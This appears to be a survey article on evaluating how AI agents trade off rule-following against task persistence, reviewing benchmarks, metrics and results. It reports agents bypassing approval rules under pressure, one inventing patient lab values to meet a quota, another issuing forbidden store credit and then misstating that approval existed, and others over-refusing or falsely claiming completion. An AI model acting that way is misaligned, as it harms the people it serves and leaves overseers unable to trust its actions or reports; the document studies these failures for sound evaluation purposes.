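# Measuring the trade-off between constraint adherence and task persistence in AI agents

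## Agents, constraints and the problem of one-sided scores

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Companies use agents to repair software, process invoices and answer customers, often with nobody watching each step. Constraint adherence means that the agent follows the rules that apply to its work, even when breaking one would help it finish. Task persistence means that the agent keeps working productively for as long as it can advance the task within those rules. Developers have several ways to make agents follow rules more reliably, but any of them may also make an agent abandon work it was allowed to finish. It is easy to mismeasure how often this happens, because the most obvious scores measure either adherence or persistence, but not both.

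### The agent and its run

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions it can call, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's payment system. The model writes a request, ordinary software executes it, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Coding agents are the most familiar kind of tool-using system. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes them as systems that read files, write and execute code, and invoke command-line tools.

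*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code and configuration other than the model. The harness supplies the standing instructions, the list of tools and the memory. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that it also controls when a run may end, which strongly affects persistence. One harness may accept the model's first "finished" as final, while another may check whether the goal has been reached and, if not, send a message telling the model to carry on. A score therefore always reflects both the model and the harness, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together.

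A run is one attempt at a task. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, write it as a sequence

τ = (a₁, ω₁, a₂, ω₂, …, a_N, ω_N)

where aₙ is the action at step n and ωₙ is the observation that follows. The agent picks each action knowing only the history up to that point, so the fact that makes an action forbidden may turn up at step 12 of a task that looked harmless at step 1. Stopping belongs in the sequence too. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, include it among the actions open to the agent at each step, as one that ends the run and leaves the environment as it was. An evaluator can therefore score a decision to stop just like a decision to send an email.

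Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ because the model's output is partly random, so evaluators usually repeat a task or use many similar ones. Anthropic's guide distinguishes two things they can check: the transcript, which is the full record of a run, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. To assess rule-keeping, an evaluator may need the outcome to see whether money left the account and the transcript to see whether the agent invented an approval.

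### A payment with one signature

Suppose an employee in a finance department tells an agent to send this week's ten supplier payments and goes home. A procedure document in the company's files requires two signatures on every payment. The payment tool shows that one payment has only one signature. The second signatory is away until Monday. The tool has an override that the procedure reserves for re-sending payments a bank has returned, but the software doesn't stop the agent from using it now. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated workplaces built around cases like this.

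The two-signature rule is a constraint, meaning a limit on how the agent may do a task, which the agent has no authority to lift. Constraints can come from a user, an operator (the organisation that deploys the agent), a document or the law. The employee has no authority to lift this one either, so "send all ten" is not permission. Lee and colleagues deliberately give that authority to someone other than the user, such as an approver, the legal team or a customer. They also include rules that nobody in the scenario can override, such as the terms of a data licence. They hold that a command is not permitted just because a tool accepts it, so the agent may not have permission to use the override even though it works.

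Rules from different sources can conflict. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents that operate websites, ranks the organisation's policies first, then the user's preferences, then the instructions for the task at hand. It defines the permitted actions as those that satisfy all three layers. Read literally, this definition can leave the agent with no permitted action when the layers conflict, so the ranking is needed. In the finance department, "send all ten" is a task instruction and the signature rule is company policy, so the signature rule takes precedence.

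The batch of payments is a conflict task, meaning that the agent cannot fully meet its goal without breaking a constraint. If all ten payments carried both signatures, it would be a legitimate task, which the agent can complete without breaking any constraint. Nobody in the example has bad intentions, and the agent can properly make nine of the ten payments in the conflict task.

Goal pressure might lead the agent to the override. The term covers whatever in the agent's situation pushes it towards finishing the task. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, use "agentic pressure" for the tension that arises when the agent can no longer reach its goal by compliant means. They trace it to scarce resources, such as a step limit that leaves no room for checks; to friction in the environment, such as a tool that keeps failing; and to people, such as a user who stresses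 urgency. If the unpaid supplier threatens to halt deliveries on Monday, the pressure rises even though the procedure has not changed. Pressure in this sense is a property of the agent's situation, not a feeling inside the model, so two copies of one model can face different amounts of it.

They also distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its designers specified its objective. The finance agent's objective has no such flaw. Its goal and the rule are both clear, but they conflict.

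Some of the pressure comes from developers, and with good reason, since an agent that gives up at the first error message is useless for long tasks. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers deliberately build in persistence through prompts and training on long tasks. In both papers' experiments, the harness adds a sentence telling the agent to see the task through, and sends it back to work up to six times if it stops before meeting the goal. Such an instruction doesn't distinguish between obstacles the agent should try to overcome, such as a dropped network connection, and those that should stop it, such as a missing signature.

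### Ways of raising adherence

An intervention is any change that someone makes to an agent or its surroundings in order to raise adherence. There are five broad families.

- Instructions put the rule, or a reminder of its priority, into the text that the model reads; the "safety prompting" that Jiang and Tang use as a baseline repeats the constraints prominently in the standing instructions.
- Training alters the model itself, so that it tends towards safer actions whatever the prompt contains, and *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this approach with separate scores for safety and helpfulness.
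- An option to quit or ask gives the agent an explicit way out, either by adding a quit action to its list of actions, as Bonagiri and colleagues do, or by letting it pass the decision to a person.
- Self-checks require the agent to examine its own grounds before or while it acts, for instance by keeping a running note of the file, tool result or instruction on which each decision rests.
- Guards are separate models or programs that inspect the agent's actions and can warn about, change or block them.

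Some methods fall between categories. Yang and colleagues train a small additional module that rewrites the agent's reasoning just before the agent acts, so the module is somewhere between a self-check and a guard.

An intervention that prevents violations can also block legitimate work. In the finance department, a programmer could add a guard that rejects every use of the override, which would stop the agent from sending the unsigned payment that way. But if a bank returned a payment the next week and the procedure allowed the agent to re-send it with the override, the guard would reject that too. A log of blocked actions would list both rejections as successes, even though the second stopped a permitted payment.

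### Why neither score is enough

An agent can avoid breaking any rule about what it may do by doing nothing, and an agent that ignores every rule may complete more tasks than any other. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for a test of 60 legitimate tasks and 40 conflict tasks. "Completed" means the agent met the full goal, so every completed conflict task is also a violation.

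| Agent | Legitimate tasks completed | Conflict tasks completed | Completion, all tasks | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores every rule | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 100% | 40% |
| Refuses whatever looks risky | 35 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 35% | 0% |
| Finishes permitted work and stops at the rule | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 0% |

The agent that ignores every rule ranks first on completion. The other three tie on violations, so that score does not distinguish the agent that does nothing from the one people would want to use.

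The completion column can also mislead in a less obvious way. An intervention that turned the second agent into the fourth would cut completion from 100% to 60%, but only by removing completions that should not have happened. Turning the second agent into the third would cut completion by 65 points, of which 40 are completions that should not have happened and 25 are legitimate ones. The overall rate combines the two, so completion on legitimate tasks needs to be counted separately.

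Both kinds of one-sided score have been common. Jiang and Tang object that general agent benchmarks count a run as a success if it reaches the goal, whatever the method, and so favour agents that skip safety rules when that helps. Levy and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents an email address to get through a form and still scores well. They propose a combined measure, completion under policy, which counts a task as completed only if the agent committed no violation.

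A safety test can make a broken agent look careful if it doesn't label failed runs separately. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a test of agents in realistic work settings, has a separate label for runs in which the agent never reached the point where it could have done something unsafe, because it crashed, left early or misunderstood the task. The general problem, in the words of Anthropic's guide, is that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization". The guide's example is web search. If a team tests only whether its agent searches when it should, it may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Likewise, a team that tests only whether its agent stops when it should may end up with an agent that stops too often.

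### What an intervention can cost

The losses to look for, besides any violations that remain, are these:

- Lower completion. The agent finishes a smaller share of legitimate tasks, for whatever reason.
- Premature stops. The agent ends a run although a permitted and worthwhile path forward remains. In the finance case it meets the unsigned payment third in the list and leaves the seven after it unsent.
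- Over-refusal. The agent declines or abandons permitted work because it mistakes the work for something forbidden, as when it will not re-send a returned payment because the option has the word "override" in its name.
- Extra interruptions. Somebody has to answer each question and consider each request for approval. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) refers to a scheme that sorts runs without action into clarification, refusal and deferment, and these make quite different demands on the people nearby.
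- Extra time and tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which developers count, and usually pay for, a model's reading and writing. A guard that reads every action adds a model call to every step. Anthropic recommends tracking delay, token use and cost per task on a fixed set of tasks.

These measures overlap, so adding them up would count some failures more than once. A premature stop usually lowers completion, and an over-refusal is often a premature stop caused by a misjudgment of safety or permission. Yang and colleagues count an over-refusal only when the record of the run contains evidence of such a misjudgment, which excludes failures caused by incompetence. The remedy depends on the cause, so if an agent fails to send a payment because it cannot use the payment tool, it needs a better model or tool, and a less strict guard will not help.

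### Four combinations of task and response

Two types of task and two types of response give four cases. An agent "proceeds" if it completes the task's full goal, and "stops" if it ends the run before reaching that goal and reports why.

| | Agent proceeds | Agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate task | Correct: the agent has done permitted work | Error: a premature stop, and an over-refusal if the agent mistook the work for forbidden work |
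| Conflict task | Error: a violation | Correct: a justified stop, if no permitted and worthwhile work remains |

The lower right-hand cell is the one where ordinary completion scores are wrong. Jiang and Tang treat a justified refusal as the right response when no plan can satisfy both the goal and the rules, and *Agentic Pressure* (2026) counts such a refusal as a success in its goal-achievement score. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates test scenarios automatically, also records whether the agent offers a safe alternative, such as by preparing a plan without executing it or passing the matter to someone authorized to decide. For example, the finance agent could send nine payments and leave a note about the tenth.

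An evaluator needs legitimate tasks that closely resemble the conflict tasks to fill in the upper row. Lee and colleagues create them by removing the rule from a conflict scenario and adding a circumstance that permits the action. An agent that stops at the tenth payment whether or not the rule applies has shown caution but not sensitivity to the rule. Yang and colleagues also vary how risky the task looks, independently of whether the agent has permission.

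Real runs fit the table imperfectly. An agent that sends none of the ten payments and an agent that sends nine have both stopped on a conflict task, but only the second has done its job. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) has a judge decide whether policy or a missing approval warranted a refusal, but how to judge stops in general needs further work. The upper left-hand cell also has a gap, because an agent can complete a legitimate task and still break a rule it had no need to break. For example, when all ten payments carry both signatures, the agent might send them through the override anyway because it is quicker.

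## What counts as keeping or breaking a constraint

A violation rate depends heavily on which events in a run count as violations. Under different definitions, the same runs of one model can yield a rate of 28%, 6% or 3%.

A definition can start from the single tool call. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, give every call aₖ in a run τ a label y, which is 1 if the call crosses a stated limit and 0 if it doesn't. The label for the run is the largest of these:

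Y(τ) = max y(aₖ, τ), over k = 1, …, N

A run therefore counts as a violation (Y = 1) whether it contains one forbidden call or forty. The violation rate is the share of runs with Y = 1, and adherence is 1 minus that rate.

The label depends on the history τ as well as on the call, because the same call can be allowed the first time and forbidden the second. In a pilot for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an agent made a legitimate payment twice. Its authorization listed the actions and resources it could use but not how often, so a check against that list would pass both payments. The agent's final answer may not reveal a violation either. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) gives the example of an agent that publishes sensitive code in a forum reply without authorization and then reports the correct fix.

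### Four versions of a violation

In the finance department, "the agent broke the two-signature rule" could mean any of these:

- Intended: the agent's written reasoning says that it will use the override for the unsigned payment.
- Attempted: the agent issues the call, whether or not a guard blocks it or the tool returns an error.
- Executed: the tool carries out the call.
- Executed with lasting effect: the money has left the account and is still gone when the run ends.

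The last three are nested, so each count is no larger than the one before. Intention is not part of this nesting. An agent that never opened the procedure document can attempt a violation without intending one, and an agent can write down a plan to violate a constraint and then drop it.

Intention is also the hardest to establish. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent whose caller wanted a refund as store credit, which requires a pre-approved entry on the account. There was no entry, and the agent refused twice. The caller then suggested that the agent's view of the record was out of date. The agent reasoned that it would try to issue the credit and see whether the system rejected it. The system accepted it, and $129.99 went to an address the caller chose. It is hard to say whether the agent intended to violate the constraint or to test the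 system, but it plainly attempted and executed a violation.

Caldwell and colleagues ignore private reasoning and count attempts, meaning any forbidden call the agent issues, even if the target returns an error. Whether to count attempts or executions matters most when evaluating guards, since a guard can cut executed violations to zero while the agent attempts as many as before. TACT-Bench leaves calls blocked by a guard out of its record of executed actions, so a lower violation rate there doesn't show that the agent itself has become more careful.

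### How much the definition changes the rate

The agents in TACT-Bench work for a simulated retailer. In the hostile tasks, a simulated customer uses a series of pretexts to press for something that company policy forbids. Where a permitted alternative exists, the customer asks for it after the pretexts run out. The headline failure rate counts a run if the agent made a forbidden call or if the database did not end in the correct state. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also separate the components:

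| Model | Any failure | Forbidden call | Forbidden call and wrong final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 48.37% | 22.88% | 18.30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.06% | 20.92% | 16.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.48% | 21.57% | 16.99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.95% | 12.42% | 9.15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.56% | 12.75% | 9.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.19% | 6.04% | 3.36% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.8's failures are unfinished tasks rather than violations. In 22.15% of its runs, it made no forbidden call or unauthorized change but did not complete the permitted alternative. Reading its 28% failure rate as a violation rate would therefore overstate how often it broke constraints.

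Another choice is whether to forgive a violation that the agent later corrects. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tool-use cases that average seven types of constraint each, including caps on the number of tool calls, rules about which tool must come first, and requirements on the length and format of the answer. A program checks every step, ignores or rejects many kinds of offending call, and tells the model what was wrong, so many of the violations it counts are only attempts.

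If all constraints must hold from start to finish, the best model, GPT-5.2, completes only 18.17% of the cases. All nine models broke a constraint in more than half of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83%. If corrected violations don't count, GPT-5.2 rises only to 24.50%, while Claude Opus 4.6 rises from 14.83% to 34.17%, the highest score. Which count is right depends on the constraint, since an agent can shorten an overlong answer before anybody reads it but often can't undo a payment.

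The low completion figures are partly due to hard questions, so they don't measure rule-keeping alone. CCTU also provides little evidence about whether models break rules in order to finish a task, because a model that exceeds a cap on tool calls may just have planned badly.

### Two ways of building a conflict task

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses performance targets to tempt agents to break constraints. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent works on a simulated company computer. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 patients a day to a clinical trial. The database holds 30 eligible patients and 25 whose lab result is just over the limit, and the agent has permission to edit the files. MiniMax-M2.7 decided that the 25 results were probably data entry errors, overwrote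 them with invented values and met the quota.

Each scenario comes in two wordings, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only mentions what reaching it would bring. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The softer wording did not reliably reduce violations. Grok 4.20's rate fell from 69.2% to 56.4%, but GPT-5.5's rose from 17.5% to 25.0%, a difference of three runs in 40. Li and colleagues calculate that Claude Opus 4.7's 0.0% is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.81% of scenarios.

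Caldwell and colleagues instead use 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent must recover a secret code that it can reach only by crossing a stated boundary. In one, the agent has an ordinary employee's login to a helpdesk and must read a code in a restricted ticket. It is allowed to try opening the ticket, but the attempt fails. A hidden function would let it reassign the ticket to itself, but the instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket. An agent that tries to open the ticket and then stops has done everything it should.

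The same task also runs without the boundary, which makes the task legitimate but leaves the environment unchanged. ODCV-Bench has no such version, because both of its wordings keep the conflict. Eight models crossed the boundary in 13% to 66% of the restricted runs. Caldwell and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for situations where a permitted route to the same goal exists, because having no such route puts the agent under the greatest possible pressure.

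### Logs, final states and judges

An evaluator can detect violations with code that searches the log of calls or compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, or can ask a language model to judge the transcript. Each method misses some violations. For example, one tool in TACT-Bench sends a password-reset link. If the agent sends the link to a stranger, the customer could lose the account, but nothing changes in the retailer's database, so the violation appears only in the log. A judge that read only the conversation would have missed the store-credit violation, because the agent stated the policy correctly and then told the caller that an approval must have existed after all.

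The dead-end design makes an automated check unusually reliable, because an agent that submits the secret code in a restricted run must have crossed the boundary. This check alone proves violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. But an agent can cross the boundary and find nothing, so a judge model with access to the full log examines the remaining runs. Among the 1,440 restricted runs, the judge found 331 violations that the check had missed.

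The reliability of such a judge has to be tested, and the available agreement figures measure different things. Caldwell and colleagues calibrated their judge on 100 runs that people had labelled call by call. In a later blind audit, it caught all 36 violations but raised some false alarms, so some of the 331 may be false alarms too. Thirty-six is a small sample, though, and a judge that misses 8% of violations would still catch all 36 about one time in twenty.

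Li and colleagues had four models score each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means an intentional violation, and took the median. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four models agreed on whether the run was an intentional violation. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.81. These figures measure agreement among models, which could all share a mistake. Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared their judge with people on two narrow questions. They found 95% agreement on whether an agent had explicitly refused and 91% on whether two written notes recorded the same facts. They used code to detect forbidden calls, which seems right wherever a rule is precise enough to program.

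### The opportunity to break a rule

How careful an agent that often fails appears to be depends on the denominator of its violation rate. Suppose two finance agents each attempt the payment batch 100 times, and the weaker one usually crashes while reading the invoices.

| Agent | Runs | Reaches the unsigned payment | Uses the override | Violations per run | Violations per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
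| Weak | 100 | 10 | 8 | 8% | 80% |
| Strong | 100 | 90 | 18 | 18% | 20% |

The weak agent looks safer per run, but it would be much more dangerous than the other agent if someone fixed the crashes. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* has this problem in its 96 scheduled runs with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The results support the boundary under test, but the researchers warn that low exposure and low task success limit the conclusions they can draw.

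Dividing by opportunities can also mislead, because the agent partly controls whether it gets one. A careful agent might read the procedure first and set the unsigned payment aside without opening it in the payment tool. If the denominator includes only runs that reached the tool, the careful agent loses credit for its best runs. It is safer to measure ability separately, with the rule removed. In ScopeBench, success without the boundary ranges from 12.2% to 81.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this measure and 35.6 points higher on adherence, so lower ability can't explain its better adherence. Caldwell and colleagues report the two scores side by side without dividing one by the other, which is sensible because an agent too weak to find the secret code may still be able to send a forbidden request.

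Excluding runs can distort the denominator too. In eight TACT-Bench runs, the model playing the customer refused to act out the manipulation, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues dropped those runs. When another model played the customer, the agents failed all eight. The exclusions removed some of the hardest cases and made two agents look slightly better than they were.

### Violations on legitimate tasks

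Agents can break a constraint even when nothing tempts them to. Hashemi Rad and colleagues match each hostile scenario with at least one honest customer who makes a valid request, and count how often the agent uses a tool that is forbidden for that request. For example, an agent might settle a valid refund by issuing unapproved store credit. GPT-OSS-120B used a forbidden tool on 6.76% of valid requests, Mistral-Large-3 on 5.80% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 4.35%. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did, although the roughly 200 requests are variations on only 23 hand-written ones.

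For the first three models, the rate on valid requests is between a fifth and a third of the forbidden-call rate under manipulation. Some of these models' errors look more like confusion about procedure than a response to pressure. An evaluator who tested only conflict tasks might attribute all of their violations to pressure and recommend a firmer instruction to resist it. That instruction could fail to fix the confusion and make the agent more suspicious of honest customers, so the two rates are worth reporting separately.

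### Severity

A violation rate counts every violation equally, regardless of severity. Suppose two agents each break a rule in 10 of 100 runs, giving both a violation rate of 10%. Agent A sends a payment a day before its approved date in all ten, costing £20 each time. Agent B does the same in nine, but in the tenth it uses the override to pay £250,000 to a fraudster. On a severity scale from 0 to 5, each early payment scores 1 and the payment to the fraudster scores 5.

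| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Mean severity over all runs | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Worst single loss | £20 | £250,000 |
| Total loss | £200 | £250,180 |

Mean severity barely separates results with very different worst losses, because on a five-point scale a loss 12,500 times as large scores only five times as high. The worst case therefore has to be reported separately.

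Mean severity can still show differences that the violation rate misses. In ODCV-Bench, Llama 4 Maverick has a lower violation rate than GPT-5.5 (16.2% against 21.2%) but a higher mean severity (1.68 against 0.71). GPT-5.5's mean is so low that its violating runs must have averaged less than 3.4, just above the threshold for a violation, and nearly all its non-violating runs must have scored close to zero. Llama 4 Maverick's non-violating runs would still have averaged about 1 even if all its violations had scored the maximum, so it committed many lesser lapses that the violation rate doesn't count.

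Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If agent B's fraud occurs in one run out of 100 on average, an evaluator who does 40 runs has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who doesn't see it would probably rate the two agents as equally safe.

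## What counts as persistence, too little and too much

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that stopped work on a multi-stage research task after four turns, or about 65 seconds. It had written down a hypothesis and announced that it was ready for the next instruction without running an experiment, though nothing prevented it from running one. An agent that worked for three hours and produced nothing would also score zero, but its developers would have a different problem to fix.

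### Capability, effort and stubbornness

Lee and colleagues define persistence as the tendency to keep working until a task is complete, so an agent that repeats a failing command for two hours is very persistent. Under a narrower definition that counts only productive work, it isn't very persistent, because the repetition makes no progress. The narrower definition is harder to apply, since the evaluator has to know whether the agent could still have made progress, but it distinguishes persistence from three things that look like it.

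Capability is whether the agent can complete a task at all. If it sometimes succeeds when given many attempts and plenty of time, it has the capability, and something else must explain its failures.

Effort is the number of steps or tokens, or the amount of time or money, that an agent uses. In Unfinished-Bench, Lee and colleagues found that prompting agents to keep going raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. These were conflict tasks, so the extra calls are evidence of effort but not of productive work.

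Stubbornness is continuing without a prospect of success, or when the result isn't worth the resources it would take. It is easier to recognise after a run than during one. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) used 147,002 records of coding runs to test whether the early part of an attempt predicts its outcome. When attempts at the same task were compared after 20,000 tokens, the paper's trained monitor ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about half the time, no better than chance. Later signs, such as the tenth identical error, may be more informative. But an agent has not necessarily been stubborn just because the attempt it continued eventually failed.

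### Measures based on single runs

The completion rate is the simplest measure and the least specific, because lack of ability, a time limit and an early stop all lower it. Partial progress gives more detail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of 46 long command-line tasks into subtasks and calculate a reward

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

where rₖ is the score on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. A run that completes three of four equally weighted subtasks gets 0.75 rather than zero, and a run counts as resolved from 0.95. Kimi K2.6 resolved none of the 46 tasks but came within reach on five, with rewards between 0.75 and 0.95. Partial progress still depends on skill as well as persistence, so it is most useful alongside a record of how each run ended.

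That record gives a third measure, the share of runs that the agent itself ends with the task unfinished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination in roughly this way, as stopping when the agent's last output does not meet the required end conditions. This definition works for legitimate tasks, but on a conflict task it would also count the finance agent as stopping prematurely when it sends nine payments and reports the tenth instead of sending it.

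The share of self-ended runs also depends on the time limit. If an agent usually gives up after about an hour, a 45-minute limit turns most of those stops into timeouts and makes the agent look more persistent. The chance of stopping at each step avoids this problem:

h(n) = (runs the agent ends unfinished at step n) / (runs still going when step n begins)

A run that finishes or reaches the time limit counts in the denominator up to that point but not after it. Small differences in h add up over a long task. An agent with a 1% chance of giving up at each step would get through 100 steps 37% of the time, compared with 82% for an agent with a 0.2% chance. Plotting h against n also shows when the agent gives up, for instance just after the first error message, but not whether giving up was a mistake.

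### The resumption test

An evaluator can test whether an agent stopped too early by resuming runs on legitimate tasks that the agent ended before finishing. The evaluator leaves the files and the conversation as they were, sends one neutral message, allows a fixed number of further steps, and counts how many runs then finish. On conflict tasks, pushing the agent to continue can lead it to violate constraints instead.

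A neutral message does not name the missing work, call the existing work wrong or grant any permission. Lee and colleagues re-prompted the agent with an instruction to re-read the request and keep going until it had finished, so their message was not neutral in this sense. They also tried a version containing only a notice that the message was automated, which is closer to neutral.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 legitimate tasks. It finishes 55, runs out of time on 15 and stops early on 30. The evaluator sends those 30 back with one neutral message and 50 more steps, and the agent finishes 12. So 12 of the 30 early stops, or 40%, were premature, and completion rises from 55% to 67%.

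The 40% figure applies only to that budget and that message. The 12 successes prove that those tasks could still be finished, but some of the 18 failed runs might also have finished with 80 steps or a second message. A message listing the missing files would probably raise the figure too, though it would partly test whether the agent can follow a hint. Even a neutral message is a hint if the agent can infer that only unfinished runs receive one. Whether the 12 stops were premature in the full sense also depends on whether finishing was worth up to 50 more steps. The sample of 30 stops is also small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%.

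A second try can also succeed by luck. To check for this, evaluators could restart the same 30 tasks from scratch with the same number of extra steps. If 12 of the restarts also succeeded, the test would have shown the benefit of making another attempt rather than of continuing the old one.

Data from Lee and colleagues show how much the number of re-prompts matters. They gave three open models ten hard optimisation problems, with the same re-prompts. Average solution quality (higher is better) rose from 0.650 before any re-prompt to 0.780 after six, and had stopped rising by the fourth. A test with a single re-prompt would have missed part of the gain. The persistent agents submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of runs, compared with 60.0% for agents in the ordinary harness, but made 2.5 times as many tool calls. The quality score counts the best solution found so far, so it can't fall and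 would not show if a re-prompt led an agent to spoil its own work.

An evaluator can also build the unfinished state in advance. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents start from a checkpoint where the work is incomplete but recoverable, so stopping without doing the missing work counts as premature. Agents stopped prematurely in 40 of 66 runs with one existing stopping controller, and in none with a rule that tied stopping to evidence. A rule that never let agents stop would also score zero, so the experiment included checkpoints where the work was already complete and counted how often agents continued unnecessarily. The paper notes that the lower rate of premature stops "is not free".

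### Early exits and timeouts on long tasks

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench shows how unfinished runs end when agents have 90 minutes. Its tasks include repairing scientific software, reproducing published experiments and playing long games. Grok 4.5, the best of 17 models, resolved 28.3% of the tasks. Li and colleagues sorted 660 unresolved runs by how they ended. The agent was still working when time ran out in 518 of them (79%) and stopped by itself in 124 (19%). Technical errors account for the rest.

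The breakdown covers only 660 of the 732 runs that did not pass. Seventeen models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, of which 50 passed. Leaving out Grok 4.5 and one of the two models tied for second place would account for the difference, in which case the percentages describe the weaker models.

Li and colleagues interpret many of the early exits as overconfidence, meaning the agent wrongly believed it had finished. The evidence is strongest for the 14 exits at a reward of 0.75 or more, where the agent had done most of the work and stopped with time left. Half of these came from one task, a set of legal matters, on which seven models stopped at rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes remaining. Because all seven overlooked the same hidden requirements, the task's instructions may be part of the cause. The other 110 exits are harder to interpret. Kimi K2.6's exits had an average reward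 of 0.11, and an agent that stops there may have misjudged its progress or given up. The reward alone can't show which happened, but the agent's final message would help.

The agents were still working when they timed out, so the timeouts don't show a lack of persistence. But the persistence doesn't appear productive either. Average rewards for timed-out runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model, so most of these runs were not within a few minutes of succeeding.

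*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other things, whether more time would help agents. It expanded the benchmark to 77 tasks, extended the time limit to three hours and graded the work every 30 minutes. Across 15 models, 42% of the successes came after the first hour. Under a one-hour limit, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, partly because it is slow, averaging 141 seconds per step against 23 for MiniMax M3. The same time limit therefore allows some agents about six times as many steps as others, so comparing persistence by time alone would be unfair to slow agents.

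Extra time also became steadily less productive. The third hour accounted for 51% of the estimated spending but only 21% of the successes, so a success in that hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first. These estimates ignore the discounts that providers often give for text a model has already processed, so the ratio between the two costs is an upper bound. Still, stopping in the third hour may be sensible even when the agent would eventually have finished.

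The successor also has something close to a built-in resumption test. Whenever an agent claims to be done, the harness checks the work and sends the agent back if the work fails. GPT-6 Astra, which resolved the most tasks (37 of 77), typically made its first claim after 7 minutes and averaged 24 claims on tasks it never resolved. A harness that accepted the first claim would have recorded many of these runs as early exits, even though the model keeps working when it is sent back.

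Runs that never passed made up 83% of all runs and produced 92% of the claims. The 92% figure exaggerates how unreliable a single claim is, because an unsuccessful run can produce dozens of false claims while a successful one stops after its first correct claim. To estimate how many first claims were premature, one would check how many of the runs whose first claim failed went on to pass. Even then, the message sending the agent back would not be neutral, since it signals that the work has failed.

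### Working past the finish

Over-persistence is easiest to see when an agent keeps working after its solution is already correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved a coding agent's changes after every step and later ran the official tests, which the agent never saw, on each version. If the first correct version appears at step F and the agent stops at step S, the lag is S − F steps, or (S − F)/S of the run. An agent that has the right fix at step 40 and stops at step 100 has a lag of 60 steps, or 60% of the run.

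For the two models studied most closely, the median share in successful runs was between 35% and 60%. Between 48% and 63% of the extra steps went on verification, such as running tests. These steps were not all wasted, because an agent that can't see the official tests needs some way to know when it is done. In runs that reached a correct fix, the first edit was correct in only 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks, so checks that were redundant in one run could catch an error in another. The lag is best read as an upper limit on what perfect stopping could save.

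Agents sometimes made their results worse by continuing to work. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, Li and colleagues similarly found 65 runs that ended with a reward more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position.

### Training on longer and shorter runs

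Training can shift an agent from stopping too soon to continuing too long, according to Dang, Just and Jia (2026) in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained four versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 59,000 completed command-line runs by a stronger model. The versions differed only in how much of each run they learned from: roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. These cutoffs did not limit how long the trained agent could work. If the stronger model made an error at token 9,000 and then repaired it, the 4,000- and 8,000-token versions were not trained on the repair.

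Each version then attempted every task in a separate test eight times. An episode is one round of command and response.

| Tokens kept | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes on vim-terminal-task | Episodes per run on that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 78 | 24 | 4 of 8 | 28.3 |
| 8K | 97 | 25 | 5 of 8 | 13.0 |
| 12K | 111 | 29 | 1 of 8 | 18.8 |
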